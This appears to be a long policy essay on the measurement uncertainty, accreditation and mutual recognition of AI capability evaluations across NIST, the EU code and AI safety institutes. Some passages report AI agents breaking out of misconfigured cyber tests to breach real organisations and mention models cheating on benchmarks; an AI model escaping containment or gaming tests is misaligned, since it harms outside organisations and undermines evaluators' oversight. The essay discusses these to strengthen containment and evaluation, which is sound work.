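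The Network calls tuning on the questions used for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends splitting the questions into three sets where possible. Evaluators study the model's behaviour closely on an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions. They then compare prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, and report the score on the remaining 20–30%, which they must not look at until they have finished tuning.

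This protection makes the final score less precise, because the score is based on fewer questions. On a benchmark of 500 questions, a laboratory might use 5 for exploration, 370 for tuning and 125 for the final score. If the model gets 70% right, the standard uncertainty is 4.1 points with 125 questions, twice what it would be with all 500. The Network accepts that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. A laboratory with 10,000 questions, for example, does not need 7,000 of them to choose a prompt.

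Splitting the questions can also make two careful laboratories disagree. If a benchmark has no ready-made split, the Network tells evaluators to make their own. Two laboratories that each pick 125 of the 500 questions at random will mostly score the model on different questions. Even if the model gave the same answer to each question in both laboratories, the standard uncertainty of the difference between their scores would be about 5 points. Laboratories that want to compare scores therefore need to agree on the split as well as the benchmark.

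### What the document leaves out

The advice covers automated tests that already exist, mainly tests of capability. It excludes the design of new tests and the interpretation of results. It also leaves out:

- tests of AI agents
- tests of safeguards, including attempts to break them
- tests of propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- studies of human uplift
- assessments that need specialists to judge whether a model works at a professional level
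- open-world evaluations, an emerging type of test

ARC-AGI-3 therefore falls outside its scope, like AISI's simulated attacks. The Network considers many of the practices useful for agents too, but notes that agents bring further problems, such as how to design the harness. Its members plan to give agents particular attention in their next best practices. The US institute has begun to fill the gap on uplift on its own. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft for public comment, with comments due by 22 February 2027. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, announces the draft.

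### An uncertainty budget for one score

The Network asks evaluators to report uncertainty but does not specify which sources of uncertainty they must include. A metrologist would begin by listing these sources. All figures in the following example are invented.

A laboratory gives a model 400 questions, four times each, and a model grader accepts 73% of the answers. Human experts check 200 of these answers, picked at random. They find that the grader accepted 10 wrong answers and rejected 4 right ones, so it counted 6 too many, or 3%. The laboratory therefore corrects the score to 70%. With only 200 checked answers, the correction is itself uncertain:

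√((14/200 − 0.03²)/200) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

The Network suggests a related technique called prediction-powered inference, which combines a grader's verdicts on all the answers with human verdicts on a sample.

The laboratory then estimates the uncertainty from the scatter between repeated runs. If the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the average of four runs has a standard uncertainty of 0.5 points. The usual formula for a success rate gives a standard uncertainty of 2.3 points for one run of 400 questions, but this already includes the scatter between runs. Removing that scatter leaves √(2.3² − 1.0²), or about 2.1 points, from the choice of questions.

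To see how much the prompt matters, the laboratory tries several that a competent evaluator might have written. The scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The laboratory cannot test every provider, but it estimates from published scores that the choice of provider could move the result by up to 1.7 points either way. Metrologists often treat every value in such a range as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of 1.7/√3, or 1.0 point.

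| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty (points) | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | 2.1 | 33% |
| Repeated runs | 0.5 | 2% |
| Grader errors | 1.9 | 27% |
| Choice of prompt | 2.0 | 30% |
| Serving differences | 1.0 | 8% |

If the components are independent, they combine in the same way as the kettle laboratory's two sources of doubt:

*u* = √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² + … + *u*ₙ²)

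*u* = √(2.1² + 0.5² + 1.9² + 2.0² + 1.0²) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

The laboratory doubles this and reports 70 ± 7%. When published AI scores include an uncertainty, it usually covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of questions or attempts, as it did for the British and American maths scores. On that basis, the laboratory would have reported 70 ± 4%, leaving out the uncertainty from the grader, the prompt and the provider.

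Doubling the number of questions from 400 to 800 would reduce the combined standard uncertainty only from 3.6 to 3.3 points, and even with an unlimited number it would still be 2.9. The laboratory would do better to check more of the grader's verdicts by hand or to average over several prompts.

Whether it should do either depends on what the score is for. France's AI safety institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first establish which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. If a government requires extra precautions for any model that scores above 50%, a score of 70 ± 7% is precise enough.

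The formula also needs a covariance term if the components depend on each other. For example, a prompt that asks for longer explanations might lead the grader to make more mistakes. The choice of prompt belongs in the budget only if the laboratory is measuring how the model performs across reasonable prompts. If the measurand is the score with one exact prompt, that component is zero.

### How much does a shared method help?

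The budget can also show what two laboratories gain by standardizing. Suppose both have the uncertainties in the table. If they share their questions, their grader and the correction for its errors, those errors affect both scores almost equally and largely cancel out when the laboratories compare results. Assuming that they cancel completely gives these figures:

| What the laboratories share | Expanded uncertainty of the difference between their scores |
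|---|---|
| Nothing except the type of test | 10.3 points |
| Questions and grader | 6.5 points |
| Questions, grader and prompt | 3.2 points |

A 5-point gap would reveal a disagreement only in the last case. A shared method therefore makes it easier to notice when one laboratory has a broken tool or a misconfigured model.

Using the same prompts and questions does not make either laboratory's score more accurate. Each score still has an uncertainty of 7 points as a measure of how well the model does with reasonable prompts and similar questions. A third country should therefore look at the uncertainty of each score as well as the difference between the two scores.

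### Statistical models for nested results

AI test results are rarely independent of each other. In the Network's July 2025 exercise, each agent had ten attempts at each of 40 Cybench challenges, and one model succeeded in about 11% of its 400 attempts. The standard uncertainty of that rate is somewhere between 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points. It would be about 1.6 points if all the attempts were independent, and about 4.9 if the model solved each challenge either every time or never, because the repeats would then add no information to the 40 results.

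A *hierarchical model* estimates where it lies by giving each level of the data its own variation. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework of this kind for AI evaluations. A simple model for comparing laboratories might be:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *overall level* + *category* + *challenge* + *laboratory*

Here *p* is the chance of success in one attempt. The left side, the log-odds, is 0 when that chance is 50%, about 1 when it is 73% and about −1 when it is 27%. Each term on the right after the first raises or lowers the log-odds. For example, a hard challenge lowers them, as does a laboratory with a faulty tool. The model estimates these effects together, along with how much challenges, categories and laboratories typically vary.

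This is especially useful for small groups. Suppose a model succeeds in all five attempts at one category of challenge. The simple formula gives a score of 100% with an uncertainty of zero, which is absurd after five attempts. A hierarchical model also uses results from the other categories. If those results point to a success rate of about 60% and count as much as ten further attempts, the estimate becomes (5 + 6)/(5 + 10), or 73%. With 95 successes in 100 attempts, the same evidence would lower the estimate only from 95% to 92%. This simplified example uses made-up weights, whereas a real hierarchical model estimates them from the data.

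HiBayES is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of plausible values for each effect and updates that range using the results. When there are few results, two laboratories that choose different starting ranges may reach different conclusions from the same data. Laboratories should report the ranges they chose and check whether different ranges would have changed their conclusions.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use similar methods in the NIST report AI 800-3. They use generalized linear mixed models, which also separate the variation between questions from other sources of variation. They tried the approach on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, and according to NIST, it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques in many cases. The approach also estimates how difficult each question is, which an evaluator could use to look for broken questions, such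 as one that strong models fail more often than weak ones.

The report also distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general, as the trade publication Executive Gov describes. Two laboratories checking each other's work on the same benchmark need only the accuracy on those questions, so they don't have to account for the choice of questions, but a government that wants to know how a model will handle new problems does.

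No statistical model can estimate the effect of a factor that never varied. If every run used the same prompt, the data contain no information about other prompts. Estimating the variation between laboratories requires results from several laboratories, and an estimate from only three would be very uncertain.

### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's guidance and the European Union's rules for evaluations have different purposes. NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests, is voluntary and is meant for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers how to choose and run a benchmark and how to analyse and report the results. The initial public draft of January 2026 appears to be the latest version, although the comment period ended in March. The Network based its own document on this draft.

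According to DCOD's account, the draft recommends that evaluators document settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, and control how many tokens a model may use so that it cannot score higher merely by using more. The draft also recommends canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters placed in a test set. If a model can reproduce one, the test was probably in its training data.

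The EU's requirements are in Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. They apply to developers that have signed the chapter and whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. In *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

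Their evaluations must have internal validity (the score reflects the model rather than a fault in the test), external validity (the score holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can repeat the evaluation). The appendix also requires elicitation strong enough to minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that the elicitation has to match both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Possible measures include more computing power, better tools and *fine-tuning* (training the model further).

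According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless they can show that it is similarly safe to one already shown to comply or they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

| | NIST AI 800-2 | Appendix 3 of the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| For whom | Anyone who runs automated benchmark tests | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk |
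| Force | Voluntary guidance, still a draft | A commitment by developers that sign |
| Main concern | Sound, well-documented measurement | Evaluations strong enough to reveal serious risks |
| Elicitation | One part of designing a test | Required, at the state of the art or better |
| Choices left to the laboratory | Benchmark, prompt, budget and grader | Which misusers to imitate, and with what methods |

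Two laboratories could follow NIST's guidance and still get different scores. One might allow 500,000 tokens per task and the other 5 million, and each could document and justify its limit. A reader of both reports would know why the scores might differ, but not what either laboratory would have found with the other's limit.

Under the EU code, laboratories are likely to disagree about which misuser to imitate. Suppose one laboratory imitates an amateur with a laptop and uses only careful prompts, while another imitates a well-funded criminal group, fine-tunes the model and gives it specialised tools. They might report success rates of 20% and 60% on the same tasks (invented figures), and each could argue that its methods matched a realistic threat. Reproducibility would not settle the disagreement, since a third laboratory could repeat both tests and get the same two rates.

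The state of the art also leaves room for interpretation. Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' practices includes pass@5 results reported for some tests related to weapons of mass destruction. Pass@5 counts a success in any of five attempts, so a model that succeeds in 30% of single attempts would have an 83% chance of passing. Another developer could use the same amount of computing on one long attempt, and experts might reasonably disagree about which method was more advanced.

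Laboratories could remove much of this disagreement by agreeing in writing, before testing, on what the imagined attacker knows, how much time and money the attacker has, and whether the attacker can fine-tune the model. Each laboratory could then choose its own prompts within those limits. Any remaining gap between their scores would mostly reflect chance or the teams' skill, and the laboratories could investigate it by exchanging prompts and rerunning the test.

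## Could organizations that evaluate AI be accredited?

National metrology institutes keep the reference thermometers, and accredited laboratories do the everyday testing of products such as kettles. AI evaluation could have the same two levels, with public institutes maintaining reference tests and accredited private evaluators running most of the evaluations. A government could then rely on a report from a foreign evaluator it had never dealt with, much as a Hong Kong importer can rely on a Lithuanian kettle test.

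*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of this kind for the United States. Public bodies such as NIST would study which test methods work and supply shared test materials. Private evaluators, which US lawmakers call *independent verification organizations*, would do the testing. An oversight body would approve each evaluator for particular kinds of work, so approval to test AI tutors for classrooms would not automatically cover testing a company's AI systems for hacking skills. The four researchers belong to organizations that work on AI evaluation, so they have an interest in the market growing.

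Parts of the upper level exist. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests every model with the same metrics, on data kept out of the models' training. NIST is starting with three tasks and will publish the results, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). The programme could grow into a set of reference tests, but private laboratories could use it to check their own work only if NIST shared the data or measured a model that they could also test.

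Neither the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science nor NIST's new programme accredits anyone. The Network wrote its best-practice document for third-party evaluators, including private ones, and expects that they will often be short of money and staff. Its members have also discussed common report templates, but the AI Security Institute lists the templates' flexibility as an open question.

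### What accreditation covers today

Kalkar and colleagues find that the criteria and institutions for accrediting AI evaluators do not exist yet. As of November 2026, no laboratory appears to have announced ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for testing whether a general-purpose model can carry out cyberattacks or help someone build a weapon.

Accreditation does exist for testing some narrower AI systems. For example, iBeta, a laboratory in Colorado, holds ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation from a NIST programme for biometric tests, including one that checks whether a photograph or mask can fool a face recognition system. An international standard describes how to run this test, so assessors can check the laboratory against it. The accreditation does not cover language models.

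Accreditation bodies have moved faster on management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI, for instance by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and auditing itself. In July 2025, the testing and certification company Intertek (2025) announced that the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had accredited it to certify organisations against this standard. In November, the British certifier BSI (2025) became the first to receive such an accreditation from UKAS. It already had one from the Dutch accreditation body.

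ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the rules for these certifiers. It adds requirements, such as what auditors need to know about AI, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems.

UKAS checks BSI's auditors, and the auditors check a developer's procedures, but nobody in this chain measures a model. The developer could follow those procedures perfectly and still release a model that completes The Last Ones in every attempt. Its certificate would be correct but would not include the model's measured capability, just as a factory's quality certificate does not give the temperature of a kettle's handle.

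National programmes in the UK and Singapore have concentrated on building up the profession. In September 2025 the British government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, with plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that assurance professionals need. Singapore has developed testing software called Moonshot and a "starter kit" for testing applications built on language models, and the Network's document recommends both to evaluators. In 2025 Singapore also ran a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers, but it did not accredit the testers who took part.

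AEF-1, released in 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, is the closest thing to a standard for independent evaluations of frontier models. It sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. According to Adan and colleagues, the evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model and should ideally be able to examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the standard also has a rule that people should not take part if they or their immediate family hold shares in the developer.

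A report that meets AEF-1 gives a foreign government reason to believe that the developer did not obstruct the evaluator, but much less reason to believe that the score is right, since an evaluator with excellent access can still use a faulty scoring program.

### Taking a cyber benchmark through ISO/IEC 17025

Suppose a private laboratory wants accreditation for Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges that the Network used in July 2025. The entry in its scope would have to name the version of the challenges, the harness, the ten attempts and the limit of 2.5 million tokens, because changing any of these could change the score. The laboratory would then have to satisfy an assessor on the standard's main requirements:

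| Requirement | What the laboratory would have to show | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Validated method | The test suits its stated purpose | Yes for the score, no for the ability to attack real organisations |
| Competent staff | They can run the test and recognise faults | Mostly, but without a recognised qualification |
| Controlled facilities | The model stays inside the test environment | Yes, if the laboratory checks every set-up |
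| Uncertainty | A reasoned estimate for the reported score | Yes for one fixed set-up |
| Traceability | A link to an accepted reference | Not yet |
| Impartiality | Nobody can buy or block a result | Partly |

A laboratory may adopt a standard method once it has shown that it can perform the method. Any other method needs *validation*, which is evidence that the method suits its intended use. No standards body has made Cybench a standard method, so the laboratory would have to validate it.

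It could start by running a known solution to each challenge and checking that the scoring program accepts it. This would catch a broken scoring program, but it would probably have missed the wrong file name that caused failures in another set of challenges in July 2025, because a prepared solution would have opened the right file. A person attempting the challenge from the instructions alone would be more likely to notice the error.

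The laboratory would also have to check whether successful models had cheated. Suppose its staff read the logs of 60 successful attempts, picked at random, and find no cheating. If 5% of successes involved cheating, the chance of finding none in 60 would be:

(1 − 0.05)^60 ≈ 5%

The staff can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, assuming they recognise cheating when they see it. To lower the limit to 1%, they would have to read about 300 logs without finding a case.

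All this validates only the score. To report that a model could attack a real company, the laboratory would also need evidence that Cybench scores predict such attacks, and very little such evidence exists. Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to disclose when nobody has validated a method for the question they must answer.

An assessor can judge the staff's competence by asking them to explain a strange log or find a fault she has planted in the harness. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest hiding some proficiency tests in routine work. An organiser could do this by submitting, under a false name, a model it had already measured. This would show how carefully the laboratory works for ordinary customers.

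Finding the assessor may be harder. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and the evaluators that developers hire. An accreditation body that recruits assessors from this pool may send people to assess their friends or former colleagues.

### When the model leaves the test

ISO/IEC 17025 requires that a laboratory's facilities not invalidate its results. A laboratory that tests kettles might have to keep draughts away from the handle. A laboratory that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models also has to protect people outside it, because a model may be able to attack them.

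AI evaluations have already led to security breaches. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. According to METR's investigation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation earlier that month.

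These failures count against a laboratory's competence even if every score was correct. An assessor could ask whether the laboratory tests its isolation before each evaluation, who watches the model's actions, and who has the authority to stop a run. But an accreditation body may visit only every two years, and a laboratory can change its set-up in an afternoon, so the assessor has to examine how the laboratory approves each new set-up. Accreditation bodies would probably also have to write a specific rule about harm to outsiders, because the general requirement is mainly about the validity of results.

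If the model runs on the developer's computers, the laboratory must still ensure that conditions there are suitable. It may also need to see confidential information without being able to leak it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, argues that new audit rules require security but give little guidance on how to achieve it. She favours secure enclaves, controlled computing environments that offer a middle way between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

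### Reference results and paying customers

ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to evaluate uncertainty, but it accepts an estimate based on theory or experience where a test does not allow a rigorous calculation. A laboratory could already draw up an uncertainty budget if it reported only the success rate on these 40 challenges with one harness.

Traceability is harder to establish. If tracing results to the international units is technically impossible, the standard allows a laboratory to refer instead to a clearly described method that others accept as suitable, supported by comparisons with other laboratories. Hardness testing shows that this can work. Cybench has no agreed reference score yet. Several public institutes could produce one by measuring a frozen model and publishing the agreed score with its uncertainty, and private laboratories could then check whether they get the same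 result.

The standard also requires laboratories to identify and reduce pressures on their judgment, but it does not forbid them to accept payment from customers. For a hosted model, the developer may control the evaluator's pay, access to the model and right to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, but Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publication have already arisen. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result could lose access to the next model, and an accreditation body could not restore that access. The problem is smaller for models with public weights, which anyone can test.

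Kalkar and colleagues want the law to make developers pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also proposes a common fund, but one started by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers. This fund would be quicker to set up than one required by law, but developers could stop contributing if they disliked the results.

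### The laws that create demand

Several new laws will give AI evaluators more work, but none appears to give a foreign accreditation automatic effect.

California's AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a covered audit without registering. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures a model's Cybench score for a customer might therefore not have to register.

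Auditors must tell California which accreditations they hold and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The state publishes this information with a warning that registration is not an endorsement. A German auditor could list its German accreditation but would still have to meet all the other requirements. The law makes an exception for accountants authorised to practise in California. If they follow their profession's standards, they count as meeting the law's rules on independence and report content. The state is therefore willing to rely on another system of supervision, in this case one it already knew.

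A second Californian law, SB 813, gives the state until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations. No developer has to use one. The state must consider existing standards, including international ones, and should, where practicable, accept reports prepared for "substantially similar requirements" if they also satisfy its own. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not limit this to American reports, so the law may leave an opening for foreign ones, though the criteria will determine how useful that opening is.

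Illinois will create more immediate demand. Under SB 315, signed in July 2026, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent audits every year from 2028 and publish summaries. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues found that the law names no authority to decide who qualifies. A foreign accreditation could help an auditor argue that it is competent, although nobody has to accept the argument.

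ISO/IEC 17025 would not cover everything these audits involve. An auditor who checks whether a developer kept its safety commitments is verifying a claim rather than running a test. Cofrac, the French accreditation body, lists a separate standard for validation and verification, ISO/IEC 17029, on its page *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*. An audit firm might need accreditation under that standard and might hire a testing laboratory for the measurements.

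The European Union has the most developed rules. Its AI Act uses *notified bodies*, independent assessors that a member state has approved and reported to the European Commission. They mainly assess certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws. Developers of most other high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, assess their own systems. Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models such as Mythos Preview. The EU's code of practice for these models requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators enough access, information and time, but does not require the evaluators to be accredited.

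A company that wants to become a notified body can support its application with a certificate from a member state's accreditation body. An American or Japanese certificate does not replace this one, even if the accreditation body that issued it has signed Global ACI's arrangement. Under Article 39, a body in a country outside the EU may do a notified body's work if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country and the body meets the act's requirements or an equivalent standard. The act's preamble encourages the Commission to seek such agreements. Recognition therefore still depends on agreements between governments, as it did under the EU's 1998 agreement with the United States.

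### Would accreditation freeze immature methods?

Assessors need an agreed description of good work, but standards bodies have been reluctant to write one for AI tests. NIST planned a standard on AI testing that would give an outline rather than detailed instructions, because the methods were changing so quickly. According to the AI Standards Hub, an ISO/IEC specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems leaves out exact metrics and thresholds because these vary between systems.

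If accreditation bodies went ahead anyway, they could keep poor tests in use for longer. A laboratory that has paid for accreditation in one benchmark has a reason to keep selling that test, and a cautious customer may prefer it to a better test without accreditation. This could become a problem quickly, since OpenAI advised developers to stop using SWE-bench Verified only 18 months after publishing it. For a laboratory accredited in that benchmark, the test could have become obsolete between two routine assessment visits.

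Supporters of accreditation can reply that scopes may be very narrow. When Bureau Veritas (2025) announced the accreditation of a laboratory in Ohio, it listed six tests, including one for water content and another for how much weight a sample loses when dried. Nobody could reasonably take that list as approval of the laboratory's work in general. A scope for Cybench could be just as specific, and the accreditation body could remove the entry once the best models solved nearly every challenge.

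Accreditation bodies also grant *flexible scopes*, which let a laboratory update its methods within a defined field without waiting for a new assessment. This would suit AI evaluation, which changes quickly, but the laboratory would have to validate each new method itself, and validation is the part of AI evaluation that experts understand least. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that accreditation start with what assessors can check now, such as technical expertise and quality management, and require validated methods as they become available.

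Narrow scopes answer the objection only if customers read them. A government could take an "accredited cyber evaluation" to mean that the model is safe, just as certifiers before the Grenfell fire read too much into a single wall test. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want every evaluation to come with a public statement of its scope and limitations.

Waiting would also leave developers considerable freedom to decide which auditors count as competent, because the Illinois audits begin in 2028 whether or not accreditation exists. Accreditation bodies could reasonably start with a few exactly specified tests and with rules for keeping models contained during testing. They have no basis yet for accrediting a laboratory for "AI safety evaluation", because no assessor could say what the laboratory would have to get right.

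## What could AI safety institutes recognize first, and what would stop them?

Like private laboratories, public institutes could start with one exactly specified test. They would not have to wait for an accreditation body, because they could check each other directly, as national metrology institutes do.

### Who has proposed recognition?

The Future Society's *Safer together* (2024), published by an AI governance nonprofit shortly before the Network's first meeting, suggests that a model tested by one institute could "gain credibility across the entire network", which would save governments resources and reduce cost and bureaucracy for developers. The nonprofit also wanted institutes to specialise, but warned that relying on each other in critical areas could be damaging if diplomatic tensions ended the cooperation.

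*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AISI and the EU's AI Office could "mutually recognise evaluation results" and agree on who evaluates which systems. Tests that need sensitive information would stay separate, and where a method is uncertain, both institutions might interpret the same evaluation independently. The paper leaves the details to policymakers, so it doesn't explain what either institution would need to know about the other before accepting a score.

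Other proposals address how institutes could divide the work. CSIS suggested in 2024 that the Network use its members' comparative advantages, with the American, British and Singaporean institutes taking on more at first. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, raises the possibility of dividing evaluations by region or subject. Neither proposes mutual recognition, but dividing the work saves effort only if each institute accepts the others' results.

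*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) recommends that institutes share some results so that those without access to a model still know what it can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that running evaluations will show where institutes need common methods, and says they will also need secure systems for exchanging data.

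Governments have so far agreed mainly to share information and cooperate. Australia and Canada, for example, signed a memorandum that covers methods, tools and evaluations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights. They found that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability, the AI Security Institute reports. Endorsing a joint finding is easier for an institute than accepting a result that only the other produced.

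### A minimal arrangement

The following arrangement is an illustration. It borrows its parts from metrology, and all its figures are invented.

The institutes begin with 400 short questions about computer security, which a simple program can score without a model grader. They choose a frozen model with public weights that is small enough for every institute to run. A written protocol fixes the prompt, the token limit and the other settings, and each institute runs the test four times. The measurand is the average share of the 400 questions the model answers correctly. Because every institute uses the same questions, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from variation between runs and the way each institute serves the model.

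A neutral organiser collects the results. The Network can draw on some expertise in metrology, since CAISI is part of NIST. According to CSIS, France's national metrology laboratory, LNE, also announced in May 2024 that it would help set up the country's AI evaluation programme.

Each institute sends the organiser its score, an uncertainty budget and the model's answer to every question before it sees anyone else's results. It also publishes a digital fingerprint of its file, so that outsiders can later confirm that it changed nothing. The organiser then publishes everything under the institutes' names. Suppose that three experienced institutes' results give a reference value of 70.0 ± 0.8%, and three others report these scores:

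| Institute | Reported score (%) | *d* | *U*(*d*) | *E_n* | Entry in the public list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 70.6 ± 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 | ± 1.6 points |
| L | 66.8 ± 2.0 | −3.2 | 2.2 | −1.5 | None yet |
| M | 68.5 ± 4.0 | −1.5 | 4.1 | −0.4 | ± 4.0 points |

L might discover that its software had cut off the model's longer answers. L's first score stays public, and L can earn an entry by measuring a different frozen model whose reference value it doesn't know. M keeps its entry, but its measurements are only precise enough to show that a model scores above 50%, not to distinguish two models 3 points apart.

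If the answer key is wrong, all six institutes will probably make the same scoring mistakes, and their results will still agree. The organiser could plant a few wrong answers in the key and see which institutes report them. An institute that misses them all may be checking only the total score.

Staff from two other institutes then visit each participant for a few days. They pick one of its past evaluations at random, ask to see how the published score follows from the logs, and check how the participant keeps models from escaping the test environment. They also find out whether the people who ran the comparison do the routine evaluations. The participant can limit the visitors to evaluations of public models if its agreements with developers require this.

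Finally, the institutes publish a list of what each can measure and how well. K's entry might read "automated question tests in English, models with public weights, up to 20,000 tokens per answer, ± 1.6 points", followed by the date of its last comparison and an expiry date. The members promise not to repeat a test covered by a listed capability merely because a foreign institute ran it. They may still repeat it if they have specific doubts or need the result for national security, an exception also found in the Common Criteria arrangement.

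### What Germany would receive

This arrangement would not yet cover The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. A model needs tools and a long token budget to attack a network over many steps, so an institute that is excellent at running question tests could still run such an attack badly. The institutes would need a further comparison, with several of them running the same frozen model on identical copies of the network. Kimi K3 might be a good choice because two institutes have already assessed it and anyone can run it.

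Ten attempts each would be too few, as they were for comparing the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. If the model succeeds about 30% of the time and the institutes want an expanded uncertainty of 20 percentage points for the difference between two of them, each would need:

*n* = 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.10² = 42 attempts

With AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, this could take up to 4.2 billion tokens per institute. The institutes could probably use fewer tokens by comparing the average number of completed steps, since steps completed in failed attempts also count.

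After such a comparison, Germany's BSI could receive AISI's score along with evidence that AISI can measure this kind of skill. The report would give the model version, the state of its safeguards, the token budget and an uncertainty that covers more than the scatter between ten attempts. The BSI could look up AISI's deviation from the reference value and read a summary of the last peer visit. Using the result would not make the BSI a member. Germany belongs to the Network only through the EU, so the BSI could sign only if the arrangement were open to agencies outside the Network.

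The BSI would still have to decide how closely the simulated company resembles a German hospital, whether the hospital's defenders would notice the attack in time, and which precautions to order. Since it wouldn't have to repeat the British test, its staff could study some of these questions, for instance by adding active defenders to a copy of the network and seeing how far a model gets.

### New models arrive faster than comparisons

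On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the median leading model kept its lead for about seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. A metrology comparison may circulate its travelling standard for eighteen months. If seven weeks is typical, the leading model could change about eleven times during a comparison that long, and few people would still care about the tested model by the time the institutes agreed on its score.

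Part of the delay would disappear because institutes can copy a model file and all measure it at the same time. The Network completed its first joint exercise within two months, October and November 2024. But that is still longer than seven weeks, so institutes cannot organise a comparison for every important model.

AI safety institutes could recognize each other's evaluation capabilities in advance, as metrologists do with published calibration and measurement capabilities. If an institute earned an entry in a public list of these capabilities in March, other governments could use its score for a model released in June as soon as the institute published it.

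This works only if competence carries over to new models and tests. Some of it should, because an institute that has learned to check for the broken scoring programs, misnamed files and missing tools found in the joint exercises will probably catch them with the next model too. It is less clear that its judgment about prompts, token limits or cheating would remain good as models change. The token limit that was high enough for the joint cyber test in July 2025 would have been far too low for Mythos Preview nine months later, so a capability entry based on the 2025 exercise would have been weak evidence that AISI could run the later test.

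The institutes could limit this risk by stating when each entry stops applying. An entry might lapse after a year, or when an evaluation uses more than ten times the token budget of the last comparison. The institutes could also check whether good results in one comparison predict good results in the next, ideally with a newer model and a different kind of test. If good results don't predict later ones, there is no basis for recognizing results in advance, and each important result needs its own check.

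### What institutes have to keep from each other

An institute can publish maths questions, but not a set of questions and answers about making a nerve agent. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026 by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends sharing different levels of detail with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the developers who have to fix any problems the evaluation finds.

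An evaluator would explain how it created and validated the questions in a dangerous dataset, and might add harmless synthetic examples, instead of publishing the dataset itself. It could send details of a successful jailbreak securely to the developer or to members of the Network, but would keep them out of public reports. The comparison results and capability list in the illustrative arrangement could therefore be public even if some of the evaluations that rely on them were not.

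The Canadian institute also wants evaluators to withhold part of an otherwise harmless test set, and probably a large part, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training material. The withheld questions then help to reveal whether a model has trained on the published ones. Suppose that a model gets 85% of 100 published questions right but only 70% of 300 withheld ones. The expanded uncertainty of the difference is:

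2 × √(0.85 × 0.15/100 + 0.70 × 0.30/300) ≈ 9 percentage points

A gap of 15 points is too large to be due to chance, so either the published questions were easier or the model had seen similar material. An institute could report both scores without revealing any of the withheld questions.

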